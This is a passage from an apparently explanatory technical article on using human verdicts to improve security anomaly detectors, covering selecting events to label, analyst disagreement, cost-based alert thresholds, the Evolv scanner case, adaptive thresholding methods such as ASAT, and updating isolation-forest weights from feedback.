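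| Random unflagged events | How often the detector misses threats | Nearly all are harmless |

Reviewing high-scoring alerts takes no extra time because they are already in the queue. But they can be repetitive. A faulty scanner that sets off 400 alerts overnight could fill a day's work with copies of one case.

If the score is a probability *p* that the event is a threat, a standard measure of uncertainty is entropy:

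entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

An event with a predicted probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 1, one at 0.83 has 0.66, and one at 0.98 has 0.14. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) lists entropy alongside margin sampling, which picks events whose two most likely classes have the closest probabilities. With only two classes, both methods rank events in the same order. An anomaly score isn't a probability, so a team with an anomaly detector would label events near the threshold instead. A team can also run several models and label the events on which they disagree, as *SAGE* (2025) describes for intrusion detection.

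*A model-agnostic active learning approach for animal detection from camera traps* (2025) also combines uncertainty with variety. It scores each picture by the detector's uncertainty and by how much the picture differs from those already chosen, giving the two equal weight at the start. The same method could keep a guard from repeatedly labelling the same swaying tree. Choosing some events at random helps to cover what a selection formula overlooks. *k-Volume* (2026) describes a scheme that decides at random, at each step, whether to use the formula or pick any remaining event.

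Random checks of unflagged events are the most direct way to look for missed threats, but they take a lot of time. In the earlier example, the detector left 998,991 events a day unflagged, and one was a threat. Labelling 100 of them a day at five minutes each would take more than eight hours and find a missed threat about once every 27 years. If a year of these checks found nothing, the team could conclude with 95% confidence only that the detector missed fewer than about 80 threats a day. Such a sample can reveal a serious failure but not a rare miss. Checking more events just below the threshold should find more missed threats, but the analysis would then need to correct for the uneven sampling.

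The choice of events to label doesn't always matter. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) tested a detector that compares pictures of objects, such as cables and metal nuts, with stored pieces of normal pictures. Choosing uncertain pictures for people to label brought no benefit. Each correction changed the comparisons for every picture, and the budget was large enough for people to eventually correct every error. The paper retracts an earlier finding that labelling without selection won in 9 of 11 categories, because repeated runs showed that the result was due to chance. Most security teams can't correct every error, so selection is more likely to matter to them.

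If writing a reason and its scope takes one extra minute per alert, asking for them on all 1,009 daily alerts in the example would add about 17 hours of work a day. It makes more sense to ask for the full record only when a pattern recurs or when someone wants to change a setting because of it.

### When operators disagree

In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) studied real verdicts from an Indonesian telecommunications company with more than 100 million subscribers. They trained three models on 559,792 events from 270 days and tested them on 74,909 alerts from the next 90 days. The company's analysts had given every test alert a definite verdict, and about half were threats.

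One model was an isolation forest, and another was an autoencoder trained on harmless alerts, which works much like DAART's network. The third used reinforcement learning, earning rewards for good choices about which alerts to escalate. The goal was for fewer than 10% of the selected alerts to be harmless. The alerts had only 503 different combinations of the seven main inputs, so the researchers ranked combinations instead of single alerts. Among each model's top 32 combinations, the harmless share was 4.1% for the forest, 0.7% for the autoencoder and zero for reinforcement learning. The three selections barely overlapped.

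One input, the category that the company's alert software had assigned, almost reproduced the verdicts by itself, with an ROC-AUC of 0.995. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen threat ranks above a randomly chosen harmless event, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Without the category, the forest's ROC-AUC fell from 0.713 to 0.407 and the autoencoder's from 0.715 to 0.432, both worse than guessing.

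Ghifiardi and Rachman checked the code and found that the category came from a fixed table, not from a model trained on the verdicts. But they warn that the company may have revised its categories over the years to match what analysts escalated, and they recommend auditing whether categories vary with the analyst, the shift or the age of the rule. Analysts may also have followed the category on their screens. In either case, a detector trained on these verdicts could learn little more than to copy the category. The exact figure also needs checking, because a logistic regression (a simple weighted-sum model) using all seven inputs, including the category, reached only 0.798.

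The researchers also asked four of the company's analysts to mark alerts as "escalate", "dismiss" or "needs more info", with model scores and earlier verdicts hidden. They sorted 6,002 alerts into four decks and gave each analyst two, which produced 13,798 valid decisions. Three analysts judged the same 2,000 alerts, which came from outside the top selections of the forest and the reinforcement-learning model:

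| Analyst | Alerts escalated | Escalations that were threats | Threats escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 62.2% | 79.7% | 99.9% |
| A2 | 17.2% | 13.9% | 4.8% |
| A4 | 24.2% | 51.3% | 25.1% |

Here "threat" means an analyst called the alert a threat when it first came in, so the table compares new verdicts with old ones, not with the truth. Threats made up 49.6% of the deck, so A4's escalations were about as accurate as random picks, and A2's were far worse.

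A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It averaged −0.021 among these three analysts. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how readily they escalate. If A1 escalates 62.2% of alerts and A2 17.2%, they would agree on 42% by chance, counting every other answer as "not escalated". Even if A1 had escalated everything that A2 did, they would have agreed on only 55%, for a kappa of 0.22. But the difference in escalation rates can't explain all of the disagreement, since A2 also escalated mostly the wrong alerts.

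Sessions also lasted only about 45 minutes, which allows 1.4 seconds per alert for 2,000 alerts and under a second per alert for the 3,027 in the largest deck. Analysts with several minutes per alert would probably agree more often.

Ghifiardi and Rachman tested whether analysts do better on alerts that two models both select. One analyst judged 149 such alerts and escalated 22, of which 16 were threats (72.7%, against 62.1% for the three analysts on the comparison deck). The difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.424). The test's statistical power was about 0.18, so it would usually miss a real difference of the size they were looking for. Only 39.6% of the alerts in this deck were threats, although the paper elsewhere gives 100% for alerts that the two models agree on. The exercise therefore provides little evidence for or against using the models to select alerts.

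Operators also disagree about reasons. In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025), two experts independently marked which events in a sequence mattered to an alert. About 40% of their markings were identical, and about 20% had little in common.

When operators disagree about a verdict, the team should first ask what the disagreement is about. Operators may disagree about a fact, such as whether the server was being patched, and more evidence can settle that. They may also use the word "threat" differently. One of Moosmann's analysts wrote that an "action was prevented, it is OK", but a blocked connection to an attacker's server can still mean that a machine is infected. The study is also inconsistent about the Windows connectivity checks. Its list of cases labels them a false alarm, while a footnote labels them a true alarm because that machine should never have produced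 such traffic. A written convention would help, such as recording "was it an attack?" separately from "does anyone need to act?".

Averaging the verdicts in such cases would teach the detector a compromise policy that nobody follows. Policies also change over time, which *REFINE* (2026) considers a more fundamental problem for alert systems than staff shortages. Keeping every verdict with its date and an operator code is therefore better than storing only the majority's answer. Having two people judge the same 5% of the 1,009 daily alerts would take about four extra hours and show how often they disagree.

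### Behaviour as feedback

Software can also learn from operators' actions without asking for a verdict. It can log which alerts they open, how long they spend on each, and whether they reorder the queue. This takes operators no extra time, but the meaning of each action is uncertain.

Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, describe the system that orders the queue of security incidents in Microsoft Defender. An incident is a group of related alerts. The system breaks each one down into components, such as the detector that fired, the attack technique and any critical machine involved, and adds up their scores:

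incident score = sum over components of (rarity × expert multiplier × frequency)

Rarity is roughly the logarithm of the total number of past incidents divided by the number that contain the component. With natural logarithms, a component found in one incident in 1,000 has a rarity of 6.9, and one found in half of them has a rarity of 0.7. Microsoft's security researchers can multiply this by between 0.1 and 2, mostly to reduce the influence of noisy components. The frequency term grows more slowly with each repeat, so that repeated alerts don't dominate the score. In an incident of average size, a component counts as 1 if it appears once, 1.8 if it appears three times and 2.5 if it appears ten times. The screen shows the components that added most to the score, so the explanation matches the calculation.

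In queues from 1,000 organisations, 92.8% of the system's top ten incidents were also in the experts' top ten, compared with 52.1% when incidents were sorted by severity. Freitas and colleagues found that, after launch, users kept the default order in 97.4% of 354,403 sessions from 4,266 organisations.

Users may have kept the default order 97% of the time because they approved of it. They may equally have never thought about changing it, or have gone straight to a particular incident and ignored the order. Freitas and colleagues exclude very small queues and very short visits without activity, but they have no comparison group with a different default. They treat the figure as evidence that people use the system, not that it makes them more productive. Microsoft could learn more by giving a small random group a different default order. If those users also kept theirs 97% of the time, habit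 would be the more likely explanation.

Clicks have a similar problem. When the new ranking and the severity ranking put different incidents in the top ten, users were 56.3% more likely to look at the alert details of those from the new ranking, but those incidents were also higher on the screen. Opening an incident isn't a verdict on it either, and leaving one unopened doesn't mean it is harmless. Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which large organisations had up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them.

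Microsoft has also built a more explicit kind of feedback but has not enabled it for customers. An analyst could vote to show an organisation more or less of a particular component. Each positive vote would raise the component's weight by about 12%. Six in a row would double the weight, which is the maximum, and six negative votes would halve it, which is the minimum. A vote is more specific than rejecting a whole incident, but like any new weight, it would also affect other incidents.

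### How giving feedback affects trust

Asking people to correct a detector may change how they see it, and so how they judge its next alerts. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) ran three experiments on this in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. In the first, 107 people reviewed 90 pictures in which a supposed AI system had marked human faces. Some only said whether the system was right, while others also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones. The researchers told some participants that the system was learning from them, but it never changed and was right 80% of the time throughout.

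The paper's abstract states that giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but the statistical tests in this experiment don't support that. Drawing boxes had no significant effect on either measure, though the effect on estimated accuracy was borderline. People who drew boxes had a significantly worse impression of how the system had changed over time. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. A 2020 study by the same team found lower trust, but the new experiment reuses part of its data, so the two are not independent.

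The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a text classifier that sorted passages into history and computer science. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the answer, and some also edited the five words that the classifier listed as its reasons. The amount of feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting obvious mistakes makes errors more memorable, whereas editing a list of words feels more like teaching the system how one thinks. They didn't test this directly, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

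In all three experiments, participants thought the system's accuracy was changing, although it stayed at 80%. Their estimates fell over the three rounds of pictures and rose over the three rounds of text. The participants were online workers and students with nothing at stake, so security operators may react differently. Still, a team that asks its operators whether last month's update helped should compare their answers with measured error rates.

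## Setting the alert threshold from verdicts

Moving the threshold trades false alarms against missed threats. To set it well, a team needs to know how much harm each kind of error does and how often each occurs.

### The cost rule

Suppose an event has probability *p* of being a threat. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed threat. The alert is the cheaper choice when

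*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

This is the two-class case of predicting the class with the lowest expected cost, a rule Elkan (2001) set out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

If a false alarm takes five minutes of an operator's time and a missed threat takes 200 times as long to repair, or about 17 hours, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. About 199 of every 200 events with that probability are harmless, but reviewing them all is still just worthwhile. The formula leaves out the five minutes an operator also spends on a real threat, but including them only moves the threshold from 1/201 to 1/200. The estimate of C_miss matters far more. If repairing a missed threat could take 50 to 1,000 times as long as reviewing a false alarm, the threshold could be anywhere from 2% down to 0.1%.

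The rule works only if the detector's output is a calibrated probability, meaning that about one in 200 of the events it scores at 0.5% are threats. Anomaly scores are not probabilities, and a classifier's probabilities can be far too high if threats were more common in its training data than they are in service. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of threats and harmless events, then run it on a network where 10 events in a million are threats. An event that it scores at 50% has a real probability of about one in 100,000. An event would have to score about 99.8% to have a real probability of 0.5%.

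LMU's *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of lecture slides, describes a more direct method, which is to measure the total cost at many thresholds on data held back from training and use the threshold with the lowest total cost. In its example of credit decisions, the cost rule gives a threshold of 0.75, but the best measured threshold for one common type of model was substantially different. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide to a widely used machine-learning library, warns that the default threshold of 0.5 is probably not the best for a given task. Under the cost rule, 0.5 is right only when both types of error cost the same.

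### When operators can review only so many alerts

The cost rule treats each event separately and assumes someone will be free to review every alert. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) distinguishes such independent decisions from "top-K" decisions, which fill a fixed number of places. Three operators who each work eight hours at five minutes an alert can review 288 alerts a day, so their threshold is the score of the day's 288th-ranked event. Only the order of the scores matters, so they don't need to be calibrated.

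If the scores are calibrated, the team can compare the two thresholds. Suppose the last event the operators reach has a 3% chance of being a threat. By stopping there, the team treats a missed threat as only about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. If it believes the true figure is 200, then events with a probability between 0.5% and 3% are also worth reviewing, which is an argument for more staff or a better detector. On a quiet day the 288th event might have a probability of 0.01%, and the operators could reasonably stop earlier. A fixed limit is most dangerous during a large attack, when there may be more real threats than the operators can review.

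### A school raises its scanner's sensitivity

Evolv Express, a walk-through weapons scanner, has a sensitivity setting that users can change. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint accusing its maker, Evolv Technologies, of exaggerating what the scanner could do. According to the agency's summary of the complaint, a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone used the knife to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Citing the court filing, Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors* reports that this was double the earlier rate.

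The summary doesn't define "false alarm rate". If it means that half of all harmless students set off the scanner, a school of 1,000 would have to check about 500 students every morning, which would take more than four hours of work at 30 seconds each. The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes the same trade-off. According to the statement, the complaint alleges that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that false alarms rose as high as 50% at settings that could detect more of them. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting aimed at knives, but said that it would still miss some knives and that schools might need more staff.

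Evolv disputed the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to NBC 5 Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. The case was settled through the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), so the allegations never went to trial. NBC 5 also reports that a school district in Utica, New York, cancelled its contract after a 2022 stabbing, apparently the same one.

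The officials changed the setting after the scanner missed one knife, which they learned about because somebody used it. None of these accounts gives the number of weapons the scanner missed before or after the change. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether the extra false alarms made the school much safer.

### Estimating missed threats from random checks

Computer-security teams have the same problem. Verdicts on alerts show how many real threats a team would miss by raising the threshold, but not how many more it would catch by lowering the threshold, because nobody has judged the events below it. Suppose two detectors each raise 500 alerts a month, of which 90 are real. One misses 10 threats and the other misses 1,000, but their verdict counts are the same. If the team counts misses only among events that raised an alert, both detectors have a measured miss rate of zero.

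Setting the threshold from verdicts can push it steadily upwards. Each increase visibly cuts false alarms, but any threats that score below the new threshold no longer raise alerts, so operators don't review them and later verdicts don't include them.

The remedy is for operators to review a random sample of unflagged events and scale up what they find. If they review 1% of these events, each threat they find counts as 100. More generally, if they review a share *q*, each threat counts as 1/*q*:

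estimated missed threats = threats found in the sample / *q*

Suppose one of those detectors processes 20,000 events a month. A 1% sample of the 19,500 unflagged events is 195 events, or about 16 hours of work. If the operators find one threat in the sample, they estimate that the detector missed 100. Adding the 90 real alerts gives 190 threats and an estimated miss rate of 53%.

The method is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. If the detector really missed 10 threats, a 1% sample would contain none of them about 90% of the time, and the estimate would be zero. Most of the other samples would contain one, and the estimate would be 100. When a sample contains one missed threat, a standard 95% interval for the total missed runs from about 3 to about 560.

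Operators can sample some events more heavily than others if they weight each threat they find in inverse proportion to the sampling rate. They might review 10% of the events just below the threshold, counting each threat there as 10, and 0.1% of the rest, counting each threat as 1,000. A single threat found among the lowest-scoring events would still change the estimate greatly. Because random checks take a lot of time, they are more practical on a smaller stream, such as alerts that a first detector has already selected.

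### Moving the threshold only when the evidence allows it

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses weighted counts of this kind to adjust a threshold automatically. The paper studies how a model can recognise inputs unlike its training data. For example, a model trained to tell healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease should pass a scan showing some other disease to a doctor.

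The paper's terms are easy to misread in threat detection because a "positive" in the paper is a familiar item. A "false positive" is therefore an unfamiliar item that the system accepts as familiar, which corresponds to a missed threat here.

| Term in the paper | Meaning in the paper | Equivalent for threats |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of unfamiliar items accepted as familiar | Share of threats missed |
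| True positive rate | Share of familiar items accepted as familiar | Share of harmless events that raise no alert |

The paper's scores are also high for familiar items. The account below reverses them, so that a high score means a likely threat, and uses the terms in the right-hand column. The team first chooses the highest miss rate it will accept, such as 5%. The procedure is then:

1. The threshold starts so low that every event goes to a person.
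2. From then on, a person labels every flagged event and a random share *q* of the unflagged ones. In the experiments *q* was 20%.
3. The software estimates the miss rate at each possible threshold. A threat below that threshold counts as 1 if it was above the threshold in force when it arrived, and as 1/*q* if a random check found it.
4. The software adds a safety margin to each estimate.
5. It selects the highest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is within the limit. If no threshold qualifies, people go on reviewing everything.

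Suppose there have been 1,000 threats so far, including two that random checks found. One threshold would miss 12 of the threats flagged on arrival and both of those found by random checks. With *q* at 20%, each of those two counts as 5, so the estimate is (12 + 10)/1,000, or 2.2%. Adding the margin used in the experiments, about 3.0 points at this stage, gives 5.2%. This is over the limit, so the software rejects the threshold. A lower threshold that would miss nine of the flagged threats and one of the other two has an estimate of 1.4% and a total of 4.4%, so it qualifies.

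An ordinary 95% confidence interval would be a poor choice of margin because it is meant for a single look at the data. Software that recalculates after every label has thousands of chances to be misled by a lucky run, and it would raise the threshold just when the data looked unusually good. The margin in the paper is an upper confidence bound that holds at all times and for all the possible thresholds together:

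margin = √( (3*c*/*N*) × [2 ln ln(3*cN*/2) + ln(2*L*/δ)] )

*N* is the number of threats so far, *L* is the number of possible thresholds, and δ is the chance of failure the team accepts. The double logarithm, which grows extremely slowly, accounts for the constant rechecking.

The remaining term, *c*, widens the margin when some of the evidence comes from random checks. It equals 1 − β + β/*q*², where β is the share of detected threats that came from those checks. If 5% of threats fall below the threshold, reviewing 20% of unflagged events (*q* = 0.2) makes the margin about 12% wider than it would be without *c*. Reviewing only 1% makes it 2.5 times as wide. Reviewing fewer unflagged events therefore keeps the threshold lower, which means more false alarms.

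### Why the wait can be so long

In the formula, the margin depends on the number of threats but not the number of harmless events, so if threats are half as common, the team must wait for twice as many events. A stricter limit also lengthens the wait. Halving the limit takes at least four times as many threats, because the margin shrinks roughly with the square root of *N*.

The proven formula is very cautious. With a 5% limit, 1,000 possible thresholds and δ = 0.2, people would have to label about 16,600 threats before the threshold could move. Vishwakarma and colleagues considered its constants too pessimistic for practical use, so in their experiments they kept the same general form but used smaller constants. They chose these so that the bound failed less than 5% of the time in simulated coin tosses. With the smaller constants, which the proof does not cover, the margin first falls within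 a 5% limit after about 330 threats, within a 2.5% limit after about 1,420, and within a 1% limit after about 9,500.

The team simulated streams with different shares of threats and a 5% limit, repeating each simulation ten times. The first and last columns of figures below show the team's averages, and the middle column is the wait multiplied by the share of threats.

| Share of events that are threats | Events before the threshold first moved | Threats among them | Events before the miss rate was within 2 points of the limit |
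|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 | 9,004 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 | 26,435 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 | 39,864 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 | 70,559 |

The threshold moved after about 354 threats in every case, slightly more than the formula predicts. The last column shows how long the system remained more cautious than necessary. Those figures varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about half the average in the last row.

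Even 2.5% is far above the share of threats in most detectors' data. In the example with 10 threats among a million daily events, collecting 354 threats would take 35 days, and people would have to label all 35 million events. The method is much more realistic for alerts that somebody must judge anyway. The Indonesian telecommunications company in Ghifiardi and Rachman's study had about 830 test alerts a day, and analysts had called about half of them threats. At that rate, 354 threats would arrive in less than a day.

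Vishwakarma and colleagues also tested the method on images, using one standard collection as familiar items and others as unfamiliar ones. The usual fixed threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar items, can miss between 60% and 96% of unfamiliar items on the benchmark they used. In tests with unchanging data, the adaptive method kept misses below 5% and gradually approached the best threshold within that limit. A version without the safety margin exceeded the limit.

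The guarantee assumes that the scores of threats follow a stable pattern. Changes in harmless activity or in how common threats are don't affect the share of threats missed, but new attack methods can. In further tests, the team changed the unfamiliar items halfway through and based the estimates only on a window of the most recent ones. With a short window, the software detected the change sooner, but the margin could never become very narrow. When the software also returned to full human review after detecting a change, a window of 10,000 unfamiliar items gave the best compromise. A security team that confirms 20 threats a week would need more than nine years to fill such a window.

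### ASAT: changing the score as well

A threshold only separates events by score, so if many threats score lower than harmless events, any threshold that catches nearly all the threats will also raise many false alarms. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) extends the method so that people's labels improve the scores too.

ASAT (Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding) starts with an existing scoring method. Each time people have identified enough new threats (100 in the early stages), the software trains a small neural network to separate them from a stock of harmless examples. Training also produces a threshold, but it may break the limit on misses, so the software discards it and calculates a safe one for the new scores, using the same kind of weighted estimate and margin. It adopts the new scores only if they would let clearly more harmless events through without an alert.

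In image tests with a 5% limit on misses and unchanging data, both ASAT and the threshold-only method stayed within the limit. ASAT eventually let through more of the familiar items than the threshold-only method could at its best. When both started from one common scoring method, the improvement was more than 40% by the end. In threat detection, this would mean fewer false alarms at the same permitted miss rate. A simpler classifier, trained on the collected labels without explicit control of misses, exceeded the limit.

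ASAT starts more slowly because changing the scores requires a wider safety margin. With the constants in the paper, the margin falls within 5% after about 580 threats, compared with about 330 for the threshold-only method. ASAT also exceeded the limit by more when the unfamiliar items suddenly switched to an image collection that was harder to distinguish, because it had specialised in the earlier collection. It then recovered quickly and again let more familiar items through.

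The proof applies when the software sets the threshold using only threats that people identified after it trained the new scores. In the tests, the software reused the training examples to set the threshold, which can make a model look better than it is. The test results still stayed within the limit while the data remained stable, and Yamada and colleagues say they don't yet understand why the reuse worked so well. A security team that needs the guarantee should set the threshold with verdicts collected after training.

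ASAT also assumes that every human label is correct, which security teams can't take for granted. Suppose there are 1,000 threats and 80 score below the threshold, a true miss rate of 8%. If operators reviewed them all and recognised 95% of those above the threshold but only half of those below, they would record 874 threats above it and 40 below. The estimated miss rate would be 4.4%, which is within a 5% limit that the true rate exceeds. Errors in the other direction can be just as damaging, because in a 1% sample, each harmless event that an operator wrongly calls a threat adds 100 nonexistent missed threats to the estimate. Yamada and colleagues suggest that methods for learning from unreliable labels could help, but they leave that to future work.

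### How many labelled threats a team needs

A team that sets its threshold by hand still needs many labelled threats to measure its miss rate. For a simple random sample of threats, the usual formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *m*(1 − *m*) / *e*²

where *m* is the expected miss rate, *e* is the acceptable error either way, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. To estimate a miss rate of 5% to within 2 points, the team needs 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02², or about 456 threats. If it can review 20 cases a week, this takes 23 weeks even if every case is a threat. If only one case in ten is a threat, it takes more than four years. Narrowing the error to 1 point would require four times as many threats.

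To estimate the detector's miss rate, a team needs threats that it could have found whether or not the detector flagged them. A collection of 456 confirmed alerts can't show what the detector missed, because it caught every one. Staged attacks and incidents that users report can supply some independent cases, although they may not resemble the attacks that nobody notices. With 20 independent cases, a team can rule out little more than a serious failure. Even if the detector caught all 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%.

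## Updating the detector's weights from verdicts

If a detector's score is a weighted sum, software can adjust the weights after each verdict or batch of verdicts. The adjustment also changes the scores of similar events that nobody has judged. It can correct a detector that scores a nightly backup higher than a password-guessing attack, which changing the threshold cannot do.

### One verdict in an isolation forest

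An isolation forest scores an event by how few random tests its trees need to separate it from the rest. That is a count, and a count is a sum of ones. Give every test in every tree a weight, starting at 1, and let φ(*x*) be a long list with a 1 for each test that event *x* goes through and a 0 for every other test. Then

Score(*x*) = *w*·φ(*x*)

where *w* is the list of weights and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add". While every weight is 1, this ranks events exactly as the original forest does. Low scores mean unusual here, so alerts come from the bottom of the ranking.

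To learn from a verdict, the software needs a loss, a number that is smaller when the score agrees with the operator. The simplest is

loss = *y* × Score(*x*)

with *y* = +1 for a threat and −1 for a false alarm. A threat's loss shrinks as its score falls, which makes the event look more unusual. A false alarm's loss shrinks as its score rises. The loss depends only on the weights along the event's own path, so a gradient step changes those and no others:

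new *w* = *w* − step × *y* × φ(*x*)

Suppose a false alarm goes through three tests, each with a weight of 1, and the step is 0.1. Each weight rises to 1.1. If a similar event goes through four tests, including two of these three, its score also changes.

| Event | Score before | After a "false alarm" verdict | If the verdict had been "threat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judged event, 3 tests | 3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
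| Similar event, 2 of its 4 tests shared | 4 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Event with no shared tests | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Changing the weights of tests near the top of a tree hardly affects the ranking, because nearly every event goes through those tests and nearly all scores shift by the same amount. The useful changes are further down, where only a few similar events share a test.

With 500 trees of 10,000 records each, Microsoft's forest contained about five million tests, each with its own weight. An event that averages 4.5 tests per tree uses about 2,250 of those weights, so updating them takes little computation. But a few dozen verdicts can't set five million weights independently. In regions that no verdict has reached, the weights stay at 1 and the forest behaves as it did before.

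### From active anomaly discovery to online updates

Das, Wong and colleagues began this line of work in 2016 with *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery*. Their method, Active Anomaly Discovery (AAD), shows an analyst the top-ranked event, records the verdict and recalculates the weights from all the verdicts so far. They applied it to LODA, a detector that measures the data along many random directions and treats an event as unusual if it falls in sparse regions. On its own, LODA weights all its directions equally, although some are useless for finding threats. *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (2017) extended the method to isolation forests.

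AAD's loss works differently from the linear one above. In the simplified form that Islam, Das and colleagues (2020), in *GLAD*, use, high scores mean unusual, and the main term is

loss = max(0, *y* × (*q* − Score(*x*)))

where *q* is the score at a chosen cut-off, such as the top 3% of events. If *q* is 0.7, a threat at 0.6 has a loss of 0.1 and a false alarm at 0.9 has a loss of 0.2. A threat at 0.8 is already on the right side, so its loss is zero and this term stops pushing it. The linear loss has no such stopping point. The tenth confirmed example of an attack pulls as hard as the first.

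*Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the linear loss as part of a simpler alternative to AAD. The paper treats feedback as a repeated game in which the software chooses weights, receives a verdict and incurs a loss. The software's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the fixed set of weights that would have done best in hindsight. For methods of this family, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of verdicts. Average regret per verdict therefore shrinks, roughly tenfold when the number of verdicts rises a hundredfold. But the loss is only a proxy for finding threats, and the paper acknowledges that losses could be low even if no threat ever reaches the top of the list.

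The 2018 algorithm uses a step of 1, ten times the 0.1 in the worked example, and does not let a weight fall below zero. A single "threat" verdict therefore takes every weight on the event's path from 1 to 0. A second leaves the weights at 0, but the software also keeps a running total that can go below zero, and this falls to −1. It then takes two "false alarm" verdicts to bring the weights back to 1. Siddiqui and colleagues tried steps from 0.05 to 10 and recommended 1, though every step they tried beat a forest without feedback on the benchmarks they plotted.

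They ran the method for 100 verdicts at a time on standard datasets. In some cases feedback more than doubled the rate at which the analyst found anomalies. On one group of harder benchmarks, the linear version found slightly fewer anomalies than the forest without feedback. The new method did better than AAD on three of six individual datasets, about the same on two and slightly worse on one.

A more relevant test used logs from three computers that a hired attack team had broken into during a US defence research exercise. The detector ranked programs, files and network connections, and the measure was how many of these an analyst would have to judge before reaching the first malicious one. The last column shows results with a second loss, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1 over all items, so that lowering one item's probability raises others.

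| Computer | Malicious items | Without feedback | Linear loss | Log-likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host 1 | 42 of 137,000 | 42.7 | 2.7 | 12.9 |
| Host 2 | 51 of 372,000 | 61.8 | 8.1 | 32.2 |
| Host 3 | 51 of 78,000 | 41.4 | 21.0 | 20.6 |

On Host 1, an analyst would have found the first sign of the attack after about three checks instead of 43. But even after 500 verdicts, the method had found fewer than a third of the malicious items on each computer, because many of those items behaved normally. The first find is still valuable, since an investigator can trace the rest of the attack from it.

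In these tests, a program took the analyst's place and looked up each answer in the attack team's records, so every verdict was correct and definite. The figures therefore measure what the update can do with perfect feedback, whereas real analysts make mistakes and sometimes don't know the answer.

The team also tested each kind of verdict separately. Learning only from false alarms usually beat no feedback. Learning only from threats sometimes started more slowly than learning only from false alarms but eventually overtook it, and on two datasets it beat using both kinds. A confirmed threat apparently helps most when other threats resemble it.

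### Microsoft's experiment with a working analyst

In 2019, Siddiqui and colleagues tried the method at Microsoft on the 300 million records described earlier, from more than two million computers. Their one analyst, a professional with other duties, could judge about 20 cases a week. The analyst saw the highest-ranked records with their explanations, checked them against much more detailed logs, and labeled each one "true positive", "false positive" or "unknown". The software ignored the unknowns and updated the weights once per batch, so that the analyst didn't have to wait for new scores after every case.

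| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round one: threats | 1 | 9 | 20 |
| Round one: false alarms | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Round two: threats | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Round two: false alarms | 10 | 17 | 23 |

In round one, the share of real threats among the definite verdicts rose from 8% to 69% and then to 100%. But when the team investigated further, they found that all the threats were attempts to guess passwords over remote desktop. The forest had learned to find more of the kind of attack the analyst had already confirmed.

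For round two, the team went back to the original weights and entered every earlier verdict as a false alarm, including the 30 real threats. This pushed password guessing down the forest's ranking and moved other events up. The analyst then gave 53 definite verdicts and found three threats, but the search uncovered a second type of attack, port scanning, which might otherwise have stayed below the password attempts in the ranking.

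The two rounds suggest that the detector learned quickly but narrowly. About 25 definite verdicts were enough to fill a batch with one attack type but helped little with anything else. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that confirmed threats help to find similar attacks, while false alarms steer the search towards something different. The results fit that conclusion, but a rise from zero to two threats in round two is too small to show a trend.

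A security team could use the steering trick, but only on a spare copy of the detector, because recording real password attacks as false alarms in the live one would silence the alerts on them. It may be easier to write a rule once the analyst has confirmed a handful of near-identical attacks, and spend the remaining reviews on events the rule doesn't match.

The experiment did not test continuing down the original ranking, so it doesn't show how many of the 20 threats in the third batch the analyst would have found without the update. The analyst also saw explanations throughout, and no comparison group worked without them. The update used only the analyst's verdicts and ignored the features listed in the explanations, so explanations could have helped only by making the analyst faster or more accurate, and the experiment measured neither. Letting the analyst correct the reasons for a score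 requires a different kind of update.

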